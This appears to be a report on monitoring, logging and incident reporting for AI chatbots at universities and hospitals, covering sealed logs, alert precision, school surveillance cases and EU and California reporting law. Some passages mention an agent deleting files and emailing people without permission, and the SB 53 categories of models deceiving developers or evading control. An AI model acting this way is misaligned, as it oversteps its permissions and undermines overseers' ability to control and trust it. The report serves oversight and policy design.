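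These figures are probably less certain than they look. Everyone learned of the surveillance at once, so Penney had no true control group, although he did compare the articles with other Wikipedia pages. News can also strongly affect this kind of traffic, as it did for the Hamas article. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they were to avoid each topic if the government were monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62, below the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) reports that other research has not found a consistent effect across languages. Some chilling effect seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

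People may also fear a university less than an intelligence agency, or they may fear it more because their supervisor works there. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) provides better evidence about employers. Almog hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator would help decide who got better-paid work. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for everyone outside a randomly chosen control group, how often they changed their answer to match the AI's.

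Workers whose evaluator could see how much they relied on AI switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the control group. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling workers that the evaluator knew of their good track record did not remove the effect. The task was image labelling, not private conversation, so the study provides little evidence about sensitive questions. But the evaluator saw only a usage statistic, which suggests that even metadata can change behaviour if the person who decides on a worker's next contract can see it.

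Surveys support the same conclusion. In *Can AI Chatbots Provide Coaching in Engineering?* (2026), 64.6% of students and 71.4% of faculty wanted conversations with an AI coach to remain completely private from instructors. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users considered chatbot conversations sensitive data. These results are weaker evidence than the experiment because people often say they care about privacy and then act otherwise.

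None of these studies compares sealed logs with open ones, which is the choice a university faces. A university could test this itself, without reading any prompts, by introducing sealed logging in some departments before others, in random order, and comparing usage totals.

### The librarians' objection

Librarians have long kept readers' choices confidential, and many libraries erase the link between a reader and a book once the book comes back, which leaves them no record of the loan to give to the police. They argue that people can't explore unpopular or embarrassing ideas freely if someone might later ask them to explain why. The same argument applies at least as strongly to chatbots, because a prompt often reveals why the user wants to know.

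An institution can store text without letting anyone read it. UC San Diego's policy already allows staff to copy electronic records as evidence without notice, but no human may review them without the user's consent or authorisation under the policy. A university can strengthen this rule by encrypting the log and splitting the key between two officials, so that neither can open it alone. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) similarly argues for a "Sealed Mode" in consumer chatbots, which would replace promises about insider access with technical limits.

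Such limits would have helped at Harvard, where administrators searched resident deans' email accounts without telling them. With a split key, an administrator would at least have needed a second person's agreement. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard measures on classroom privacy* (2015) describes how the episode led the university to write a policy on access to electronic communications.

This reply answers the worry about curious staff, but only part of the worry about the state. Two officials who can refuse a dean's request generally can't refuse a valid court order, and UC San Diego exempts subpoenas and search warrants from its approval procedure. The librarians are right that only deletion fully protects a reader. A short retention period limits how much a court can obtain, and a university can exclude its library and counselling assistants from content logging. For a general gateway, sealed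 logs seem a fair compromise.

### A sample rule for a university

The rule below is for a general gateway at an American university. A European university would first need to assess the privacy risks and consult its staff representatives. A hospital would need a separate rule for patient records.

1. For each request, the gateway records the time, user code, network address, model, size, cost and any filter result. For agents, it also records each action, what triggered it and whether a person approved it. It deletes these records after six months, unless the law requires a longer period.
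2. The gateway encrypts prompts and responses and deletes them after 30 days. The library and counselling assistants store no content. Software may scan text for misuse, and the university publishes a general description of what it looks for.
3. Staff may ask to open content if a provider has sent a warning about a specific code, if an alert remains unexplained after they have checked the metadata, if there is reliable evidence of a serious breach of law or policy, if the law requires it, or if the user consents. Suspected cheating, poor work performance and criticism of the university are not grounds. Staff may preserve the relevant text while they wait for a decision, but may not read it.
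4. Two people must approve: the privacy officer, and either the head of student affairs (for students) or the provost (for everyone else). Each holds one part of the key and names a deputy. Anyone with a conflict of interest steps aside. For faculty records, the provost first consults the chair of the academic senate in writing.
5. The request names the user code, dates, search terms and people who will read the results. If someone's life is in danger, any two of the approvers and their deputies may open the minimum necessary at once, and the usual approvers review the decision the next working day.
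6. The university tells the user what it opened and why within 14 days. Only its lawyers can authorise a delay, for a stated reason, and they must reconsider it every 30 days.
7. Each year the university publishes the number of requests, approvals and refusals, the grounds for them, how many people's content staff read, and how many notices it delayed. A committee that includes faculty and students checks a sample of the decisions.

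Much of this already exists in university email policies. UC San Diego requires requesters to explain who will search, for what and how, and splits approval between student affairs and academic affairs. UC Davis requires the written consultation about faculty records, and UC Santa Cruz's *UCSC Authorization Form for Access to Electronic Communications Records Without Consent* requires legal advice before anyone withholds notice. Harvard's draft policy included faculty oversight, according to Harvard Magazine's *Electronic communications policy draft released by Harvard for comment* (2014). These policies may already cover some AI chats. The University of California is buying ChatGPT Edu for all students and faculty, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Its campuses should confirm that the same protections apply.

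The UC Office of the President does not count automated inspection as access without consent when it is meant to protect the university's own systems. Scanning for stolen keys clearly falls under this exemption, but scanning for dangerous biology may not, so a university should authorise that explicitly. The gateway can scan each request before sealing it. If the university also uses customer-held records, the two-person key will restrict human readers but not the provider's software.

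Thirty days is long enough to investigate the warning in the chemistry example, but too short to investigate a slow attack. Keeping metadata for six months partly solves this, because it would cover an episode as long as JSTOR's trouble with MIT, which lasted more than three months.

Requiring two approvers need not cause dangerous delays. Harvard's oversight committee reviewed the search for the sender of an emailed bomb threat and concluded that the policy's procedures had not unduly slowed it. The workload also looks manageable. Harvard University's *Electronic Communications Policy Oversight Committee* lists 39 searches in the 2018 fiscal year, 31 of them for legal matters, and 124 requests in 2023. UC Santa Barbara recorded one request for access without consent in 2018–19. AI alerts could raise these numbers considerably, especially if most of the alerts are false.

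Published counts also need clear definitions. Harvard reports that in some recent years the vast majority of requests were only to preserve data, so a reader who assumed that every request led to an opened mailbox would greatly overestimate the intrusion. UC Santa Barbara warns that its figures may be too low because they omit secret legal orders sent directly to vendors, which the university may never learn about. A university that publishes "two conversations opened this year" should add that the count includes only the cases it knows of.

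## Detecting misuse and reviewing alerts

An institution that seals its logs still has to decide which conversations a person should read. Nobody can read millions of them, so software has to make the first selection. But serious misuse is so rare that most of the people flagged by even accurate software are innocent. The institution therefore needs several checks between an alert and any action against a user.

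### From alert to appeal

Suppose a master's student in toxicology asks a university's chatbot how much of a common pesticide would kill an adult. An automatic filter scans every message that members send, and it raises an alert for this one. The filter needs only the text and a description of what the institution is looking for. It should flag too much rather than too little, because later checks can dismiss a false alert but cannot recover a case that the filter missed.

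Next, a slower and more capable program checks the alert in context. It needs the rest of the conversation, any recent alerts about the same user code and ideally the user's department. It can probably dismiss the alert if the student has spent an hour on exposure limits for farm workers, but it should pass the alert on if the earlier messages are about a flatmate the student hates. After buying newer monitoring software from Gaggle, the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, kept running an old filter that only matched keywords. In that period, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, the old filter produced 546,572 detections, and a large majority were false because it could not judge context.

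The user is sometimes the best source of context. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a chatbot for students that asks "did I get that right?" when its software detects a risk of serious harm. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how bad it is, points to a crisis line and helps write a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff by email and text. This design seems good for self-harm, because many struggling students will accept help. It would do little against someone planning a crime, because that person will say no.

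A trained person then reviews the remaining alerts. The reviewer needs to see the relevant passage and the reason it was flagged, but usually not the user's name. The reviewer also needs enough expertise to judge the passage. One person can't cover every subject, so a university might send alerts about self-harm to a counsellor, stolen keys to its security team and biology questions to its biosafety officer.

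O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor schoolchildren and found that only six reported having a human review team. They list Gaggle among the companies without one. However, Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describe Gaggle employees checking screenshots before the company alerts a school, so company websites evidently don't always reflect what the companies do.

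Anyone who contacts or restricts a user needs to know the user's name, how urgent the danger is, and who should approach the user. Staff should cancel a stolen key at once, but they should usually ask about a puzzling prompt before acting. Speed matters more when a life may be at risk. The study protocol *A Digital Mental Health Solution to Improve Social, Emotional, and Learning Skills* allows about 30 minutes for a clinician to review a flag and notify the school.

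Automatic escalation can be very harmful. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends teased her about her complexion and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, and Gaggle's software flagged it. Police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A state law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so there was little chance for anyone to read the rest of the chat first. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended.

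Finally, the user should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, can reverse it, and has access to the evidence. In Lawrence, the software flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' accounts. Students could show that this was a false alarm only because some had backups on their own devices. An institution should therefore keep flagged material until the appeal deadline has passed, and use successful appeals to correct the filter, as Lawrence later did with its settings.

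### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose, with invented figures, that members of a large institution have 3 million conversations with its AI service in a month, and that 30 involve serious misuse. A filter detects 90% of the real cases, or 27. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent conversations, or about 3,000, so staff receive about 3,027 alerts. The *precision*, the share of alerts that turn out to be real misuse, is about 0.9%. At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 500 hours to review, which is a month's work for roughly three full-time staff.

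Now suppose that a second check keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real cases | False alerts | Precision | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the filter | 27 | 3,000 | 0.9% | About 500 hours |
| After the second check | 24 | 60 | 29% | 14 hours |

The review work falls from three jobs to about two days a month, but the institution misses about six of the 30 real cases instead of three, so the two programs together detect 81%. This is probably a good trade, because a reviewer with 3,000 alerts would hurry and miss real cases anyway. Without a second check, the filter would need a false-alarm rate about 45 times lower to reach the same precision.

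The calculation optimistically assumes that the second program is as accurate on conversations the filter wrongly flagged as on any others. If both programs treat any mention of a lethal dose as suspicious, the second will repeat most of the filter's false alerts about toxicology questions. If it kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, about 624 alerts would remain and take 104 hours to review. The best remedy is to give the second program information that the filter lacked, such as the user's field of study.

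Even 84 alerts a month may be too many for a university that seals its logs. If reviewers had to open the text for every alert, they would need about 1,000 approvals a year, roughly eight times the number of requests that Harvard's oversight committee recorded in 2023. Reviewers should therefore try to resolve each alert from the metadata first.

A small college with 1% of the traffic would get about 30 alerts a month from the filter alone, which one person could review in five hours. But a real case would arrive only about once every four months, after more than a hundred false alerts, and a reviewer who has dismissed that many in a row may well dismiss the real one too.

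### What schools have learned from monitoring

American school districts have by far the most experience with this kind of monitoring. Thousands of them use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices, mostly for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined, 12 reported monitoring students 24 hours a day, including outside school. The figures below come from the two Associated Press investigations.

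| District | Gaggle alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in 10 months | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues; over 200 were homework |
| Vancouver, Washington | Nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment | One counsellor says the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | Close to 1,000 in a school year | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
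| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

Lawrence provides the best estimate of precision, because reporters obtained the district's own assessments through a records request. Slightly more than a third of its alerts raised a real concern. This is much higher than 0.9%, probably because distress is far more common among teenagers than serious misuse is among AI users, and because Gaggle's staff had already removed some false alarms. A university should not expect the same precision when looking for bioweapons work. The Lawrence figure doesn't measure how many students in danger the software missed.

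The software has helped some students. The Vancouver counsellor told reporters that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls. In another Washington district, a student who may have been a trafficking victim used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing they would read the messages. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

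Nobody knows whether students are safer overall. Bryan and Lurye report that no independent research shows a measurable fall in suicide or violence, and cite a 2023 study by the research institute RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Gaggle has claimed that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the company designed the measure. The 72 hospitalisations in Polk County may mean that the software found 72 children in grave danger, or that worried adults overreacted. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic.

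A fair comparison would also include other uses of the money. Vancouver's contract costs $328,036 over three years, about as much as one extra counsellor. A RAND researcher pointed out that more alerts don't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

The harms are better documented than the benefits. In the Vancouver records, reporters found at least six students whom alerts had potentially outed to school officials as gay or transgender. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023, after its school board heard that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. In Owasso, a girl who learned of the monitoring stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

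The alerts can also leak. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents that opened without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff can respond quickly from their phones at night. A university could avoid this risk by putting only a code and a severity level in the alert and keeping the text behind its usual sign-in.

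Error rates from one product may not hold for its replacement. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the Lawrence school district switched from Gaggle to a similar service, ManagedMethods, while defending a lawsuit over Gaggle. The district would have to measure false alarms again to know whether students were better off.

Some schools now monitor students' conversations with AI. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports on nearly 1.2 million interactions in more than 1,300 districts, which the monitoring company Securly collected and analysed. About 20% broke district rules, but 95% of those were attempts to get the AI to do schoolwork. Securly's software flagged 2% of all interactions as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4% of web searches.

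Securly gave no false-alarm rate. Its chief executive noted that the company has had years to refine its search monitoring but has only just begun monitoring AI use, so some of the gap may be false alarms. If software flagged 2% of the 3 million conversations in the example above, reviewers would have 60,000 alerts a month, which would take 10,000 hours to review. A university that copies a school's broad definition of "unsafe" will probably overwhelm its staff.

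One of Securly's cases supports monitoring by institutions. A student searched the web several times about anatomy and then asked an AI tool about suicide. The AI's provider could see only the question, while the school's software could connect it with the searches. But universities rarely control their students' laptops, and adults have a stronger claim to be left alone.

### What hospitals have measured

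Published studies of hospital assistants contain much less about misuse. In *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center*, Black, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,503 conversations from 11 months at Stanford's children's hospital. Physicians labelled random samples, and a model classified the rest. More than half of the use was for writing emails and documents. Some requests had nothing to do with work, such as those for a joke or the price of Tesla shares.

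The more worrying category was medical questions, which made up 5.9% of use even though 98% of users with a known role were not clinicians. One prompt described a patient on several epilepsy drugs and asked for possible diagnoses, which would be routine from a doctor but alarming from a receptionist. Black and colleagues suggest that such questions came from the few clinicians on the system or from staff who deal with insurers. They could not check this because they had only de-identified logs and inconsistent job labels, but the hospital could have.

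The study recommends a live dashboard that shows use by category and department, with alerts for unusual trends, such as a sudden rise in clinical questions from a non-clinical department. This is a sensible way to find training needs, and it is fairly private because managers would see totals instead of conversations. It would not identify an individual malicious user, and the study did not count deliberate misuse.

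*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* covers another hospital-wide assistant, with 1,028 users and 14,910 conversations over five months. Staff mostly used it to find information (36.8%) and summarise it (26.5%). A nurse snooping on a neighbour's records would also be finding and summarising information, so these categories can't be used to detect snooping.

The closest thing to a measured rate of unsafe results is for the model's advice, not its users' behavior. In the trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel graded 1,000 AI outputs that accompanied the system's red alerts. It judged 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 1.1% clearly so. The panel also judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of the encounters, so a reviewer who checked only the AI's text would have missed the larger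 problem. An institution could measure the precision of its alerts the same way, by having experts grade a fixed sample.

These studies set out to measure adoption, types of use or clinical safety, so, like the Fontys pilot, they are weak evidence that misuse is absent. It is still plausible that misuse of hospital assistants is rare, since staff sign in under their own names and often know that the hospital keeps logs.

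### Calculating what the institution adds

An institution's monitoring helps only if it catches misuse that the provider would have missed. A simple formula gives the added share:

added share = coverage × share the provider misses × share of those the institution detects × share it acts on

*Coverage* is the share of members' AI use that passes through the institution's own service. Suppose coverage is 40% and the provider alone catches 50% of misuse. Of 100 cases of misuse, 40 pass through the institution's service, and the provider catches 20 of those. The institution detects 81% of the other 20, as in the earlier calculation, and acts in time on 90% of what it detects. It therefore stops about 15 more cases (100 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.81 × 0.90 ≈ 14.6), adding about 15 percentage points to the provider's 50%.

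Changing one figure at a time shows how fragile this is.

| Assumption | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| The original figures | 15 |
| Staff act on only half of what they detect | 8 |
| The institution detects 30% of what the provider misses | 5 |
| Only 10% of misuse passes through the gateway | 4 |
| The provider already catches 90% | 3 |

At least two of the original figures are probably too generous. The cases a provider misses tend to be the difficult ones, so an institution with similar software is unlikely to detect 81% of them. People who intend serious harm have a reason to avoid a service linked to their name, so the gateway's share of misuse is probably smaller than its share of use. For biological or cyber misuse, an added share of a few percentage points seems more realistic than 15.

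For snooping in patient records, by contrast, coverage is close to 100% and the provider catches almost none of it. With the same detection and response rates, the hospital would add about 73 percentage points.

The added share can even be negative. Suppose the provider's detection on the gateway falls from 50% to 35% once an institution switches to customer-held records. If the institution's staff then act on only a tenth of what their software detects, the two together catch about 16 of the gateway's 40 cases, while the provider alone would have caught 20 without the switch.

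### How much use bypasses official tools

Surveys show that much AI use happens outside the tools that institutions provide. The higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE surveyed 1,960 people in autumn 2025 for *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*. It found that 56% of respondents had done work using AI tools that their institution did not provide. Only 54% knew of any policy on using AI at work, although 94% had used it in the previous six months.

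The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found a similar pattern among employees in 47 countries. Of those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer (respondents could choose both). GPs in Britain also appear to depend heavily on public tools. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* found that a quarter of 1,005 GPs used generative AI in their work, and 71% of those GPs used ChatGPT.

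These surveys count people, but the formula uses a share of use. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day through the university's gateway and one a month through a personal account still counts among the 56%. The 40% coverage in the example is therefore a guess, and some institutions will fall far below it. Rader and colleagues found that 13.6% of employees at Boston Children's Hospital requested access to the internal chatbot in its first 14 months. Of those, 52.8% ever used it, or about 7% of all staff. Some who did not use it, or soon stopped, already had another AI platform.

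Whether monitoring drives people away is harder to establish. The Melbourne survey asked about bans and policies but not about monitoring. It found that inappropriate use was most common where employers had banned generative AI, at 67%, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. But employees without a policy have fewer rules to break, and some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already careless.

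Convenience seems to be a major reason physicians use unauthorised AI tools. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers from 357 physicians who used AI. Some described using unauthorised tools, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and devices, for second opinions, paperwork and keeping up with research. They wanted to save time and make up for gaps in official systems. The answers date from the winter of 2023–24, when official tools were scarcer, and they do not show how many physicians did this. Still, they suggest that many doctors would switch to a good official assistant, even if it kept logs.

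Monitoring probably deters embarrassing questions more than other questions. The Vancouver counsellor said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". If a distressed student moves to a personal account, the university loses its chance to help, though the provider's own safeguards still apply.

An institution can't tell from gateway totals alone whether people have moved to outside AI services or are using AI less. It could also count traffic from its network to those services, without recording who sent it. If gateway use falls after monitoring begins and outside traffic rises, some use has probably moved. Neither count includes traffic from students who switch to mobile data, so the true shift could be larger.

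### Testing with planted cases

Planting fake cases and counting how many the system catches is a better way to discover what it misses than reading a random sample of conversations. Airports test their baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray display. If there were 30 serious cases in 3 million conversations, someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding even one, and would intrude on thousands of people.

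Staff outside the review team would write conversations that imitate misuse and send them from test accounts without telling the reviewers when. The test cases should include a stolen key, a task split across several days, and an insider with a plausible excuse. They should also include harmless conversations that resemble misuse, such as the toxicology student's, to measure false alarms.

Suppose the university plants 50 cases of misuse. The filter flags 45, the second check keeps 40, reviewers recognise 32 as serious, and someone contacts the test user within a day in 20. The software worked quite well, but the institution responded in time to only 40% of the cases. A better filter would help little, but the university might respond in time to many more cases if it had a second reviewer or someone on duty at weekends.

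If the filter catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its true detection rate for similar cases could reasonably be from about 78% to 97%. The university could get a more precise estimate by planting a few cases each week and combining the results over a year, which would also give reviewers some practice at recognising real misuse.

The same test can measure how much the university's checks add if the provider reveals which cases its own checks caught. Suppose the provider flags 25 of the 50 cases, and the university's software and reviewers find 15 of the other 25. The university then detects 60% of what the provider misses and can use that figure in the formula instead of assuming 81%.

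Institutions that use fake conversations to test their misuse detection should agree on the test with the provider first, because a series of realistic requests about pathogens could put the whole organisation's access at risk. If the provider refuses, the institution can insert the conversations into its own logs without sending them to a model. This tests its filter and staff, but not the provider. The conversations should imply dangerous intent without containing instructions that would be harmful if leaked.

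Planted test cases probably make a system look better than it is. Real attackers have more time and imagination than a university's testers, and reviewers may learn to recognise a test account with no history. The results would still be better evidence than most institutions now have. O'Daffer and colleagues suggest testing school surveillance systems in practice because companies' marketing contains so little information about how well they work.

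Tests of suicide alerts need particular care because searching for a fictional student takes a counsellor away from real ones. Someone who knows about the test should watch each case and stop it before staff call the police or an ambulance.

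## Reporting incidents

Once a reviewer confirms that an alert is real, the institution has to decide who else needs to know. A provider can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, and a university can't warn another about a stolen login unless it knows whom to email. But every report also passes on information about a student, patient or employee, possibly to someone who will misread it.

### Four kinds of incident

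*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It defines an incident as an event that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have done so. Near misses belong in the definition because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. But taken literally, "could have" would cover a large share of a chatbot's wrong answers. A workable rule is to report a near miss if someone had to step in to prevent harm, or if only luck prevented it.

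| Kind of incident | Whom to tell | Minimum facts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, such as a member seeking help with malware | The provider; police if someone is in danger or the law requires it | User code, times, model, type of misuse, what the institution has done about the account | Within 24 hours; at once if a life is at risk |
| Harm to a user or patient, such as a wrong dose | Emergency services or the treating clinician; then the safety team, the vendor and any regulator the law names | What the AI produced, what people did with it, the outcome, the product and version | Care at once; the vendor within one working day if the fault could recur |
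| Harmful behaviour by a model or agent, such as deleting files without permission | The provider; other institutions that use the same agent; a regulator if the case meets a legal threshold | The task, the agent's permissions, each action it took, the model version, whether staff could reproduce it | The same day if others may be at risk; otherwise within three working days |
| Compromised credentials | The institution's security team; the provider; other services that the same login opens | Which key or code (never the key itself), first and last suspicious requests, source addresses, volume, time of cancellation | Within four hours of confirming the theft |

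Most of these deadlines are suggestions. The 24-hour deadline for misuse matches the one OpenAI already sets for institutions with special access to its biology models. Privacy law adds its own deadlines if an incident exposes personal data. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and HIPAA gives a hospital at most 60 days to tell the patients affected.

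Some incidents fit two rows. If a thief uses a student's key to write malware, the university should treat the incident first as a stolen key, because cancelling the key also stops the malware requests. In every case, the institution should send the first report with whatever facts it has, and can correct it in a later one. The first report rarely needs to include the user's name or the full conversation.

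### What European law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches most of its duties to *high-risk* systems, which it defines largely by their use. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its work a *deployer*. A university that runs exam-monitoring software is a deployer, and the legal "provider" is the software company, which may not be the company that trained the underlying model. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must do the following:

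- It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the national regulator without undue delay.
- It must keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as it controls them, for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.
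- If it identifies a *serious incident*, it must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider to report to the regulator as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure. If a hospital can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself.

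Deployers do not have these duties yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. These include systems used in education, employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, which should include many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so its date may not have formally moved, but it has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

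Even after those dates, a general chat service will often fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act's list for education covers deciding admissions, assessing students and detecting cheating in exams, and its list for employment covers recruiting and evaluating staff. A chatbot that helps people draft emails does none of these. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay does not apply to the transparency duty for systems that interact directly with people. That duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and it does not cover incidents.

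A university can also make a chatbot high-risk by changing its use. If a department starts marking essays with the campus chatbot, Article 25 may make the university the system's legal provider, because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The university would then have to meet the 15-day deadline itself. The boundary is still somewhat uncertain. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July. An institution should therefore list the uses it has approved and check each new one before staff rely on it.

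Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty covers some of what the high-risk rules leave out. But a provider can report only the incidents it knows about, and no equivalent rule requires a university to tell the provider about incidents on a general chat service.

### What California collects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also puts the duty on the companies that build the models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate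 authority, such as the police. The term covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. The law defines such risks by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps to create a weapon, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.
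- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Hospitals and universities will rarely see any of these incidents. A stolen gateway key gives no access to the weights, and a wrong dose in a summary is an error rather than a loss of control. The research agent that deleted files and emailed participants might count as out of control, but it injured nobody. An injury caused by a hospital's agent could qualify, and the hospital would probably know about it before the developer.

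An institution that sees a serious incident can report it voluntarily. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Its annual summaries, which start in 2027, will cover only the incidents it has reviewed, so a hospital's report could go unread and be left out of them. The reporting form must also ask why the incident qualifies as critical, which will discourage reports of near misses.

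The narrow definition is reasonable because an emergency office that received every chatbot error would struggle to find the urgent cases. But it means that ordinary observations from institutions reach the state mainly by chance. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours, but a shorter deadline for developers does little to get their customers' observations reported.

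California may expand its incident reporting rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, concludes that the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A week later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting. These proposals would place the new duties on AI companies. At little cost, the state could also add a separate, shorter form for hospitals, universities and agencies, and commit to having someone read the submissions.

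### Safety reports from hospitals

Hospitals already have systems for reporting mistakes. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which recommends that hospitals treat an AI tool's unsafe recommendation, biased output or sharp drop in performance after an update like any other patient safety event. It recommends that staff record the event internally and that the hospital then, where appropriate, send a version without identifying details to an independent body that can share the lesson.

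The guidance lists several existing ways to report incidents, including the Joint Commission's own process for the most serious events. Another is a *Patient Safety Organization* (PSO), a federally listed body that collects confidential reports from many hospitals. CHAI is setting up a Health AI Registry, which National Law Review describes as pooling blinded safety reports so that the industry can learn from them.

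All of this reporting is voluntary. Joint Commission and CHAI argue that mandatory reporting could burden hospitals and hold back useful tools. The certification programme that followed is also voluntary, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission releases voluntary responsible use AI healthcare certification*. If the AI is a regulated medical device, however, the law gives a hospital 10 working days to tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration about a death the device may have caused. A general assistant that drafts notes is usually not a regulated medical device.

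Small hospitals will find even the voluntary version difficult. Under the guidance, hospitals should have a designated person with suitable technical expertise, test each tool regularly, and have someone to handle AI safety reports. In a rural hospital with 25 beds, one person may already manage the computers, the privacy rules and half of the quality programme. Joint Commission and CHAI suggest scaling the effort to the setting and using existing committees. This helps, but a committee of busy nurses may still not recognise that a software update caused an odd dose.

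Small hospitals also have the most to gain from pooling reports. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, a small hospital that uses the tool 500 times a month will see it about once every 20 months and will probably attribute it to a doctor's fatigue. Together, a hundred such hospitals would see it about five times a month. For a small hospital, a two-minute form that goes straight to a patient safety organization (PSO) or the vendor is probably worth more than a local AI committee.

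Even a well-staffed hospital may be unable to explain what went wrong, because the vendor or developer often holds the logs. When an AI summary leaves out a patient's allergy, the hospital has the summary and the patient's record, but it may not have the exact text that the software sent to the model, the hidden instructions, the model version or the filter results. Without these, it can't tell whether the software failed to retrieve the allergy list, the model omitted the allergy despite receiving the list, or an update the previous night changed how summaries work. The software vendor is responsible for fixing a retrieval failure, while an omission by the model is mostly the model developer's responsibility.

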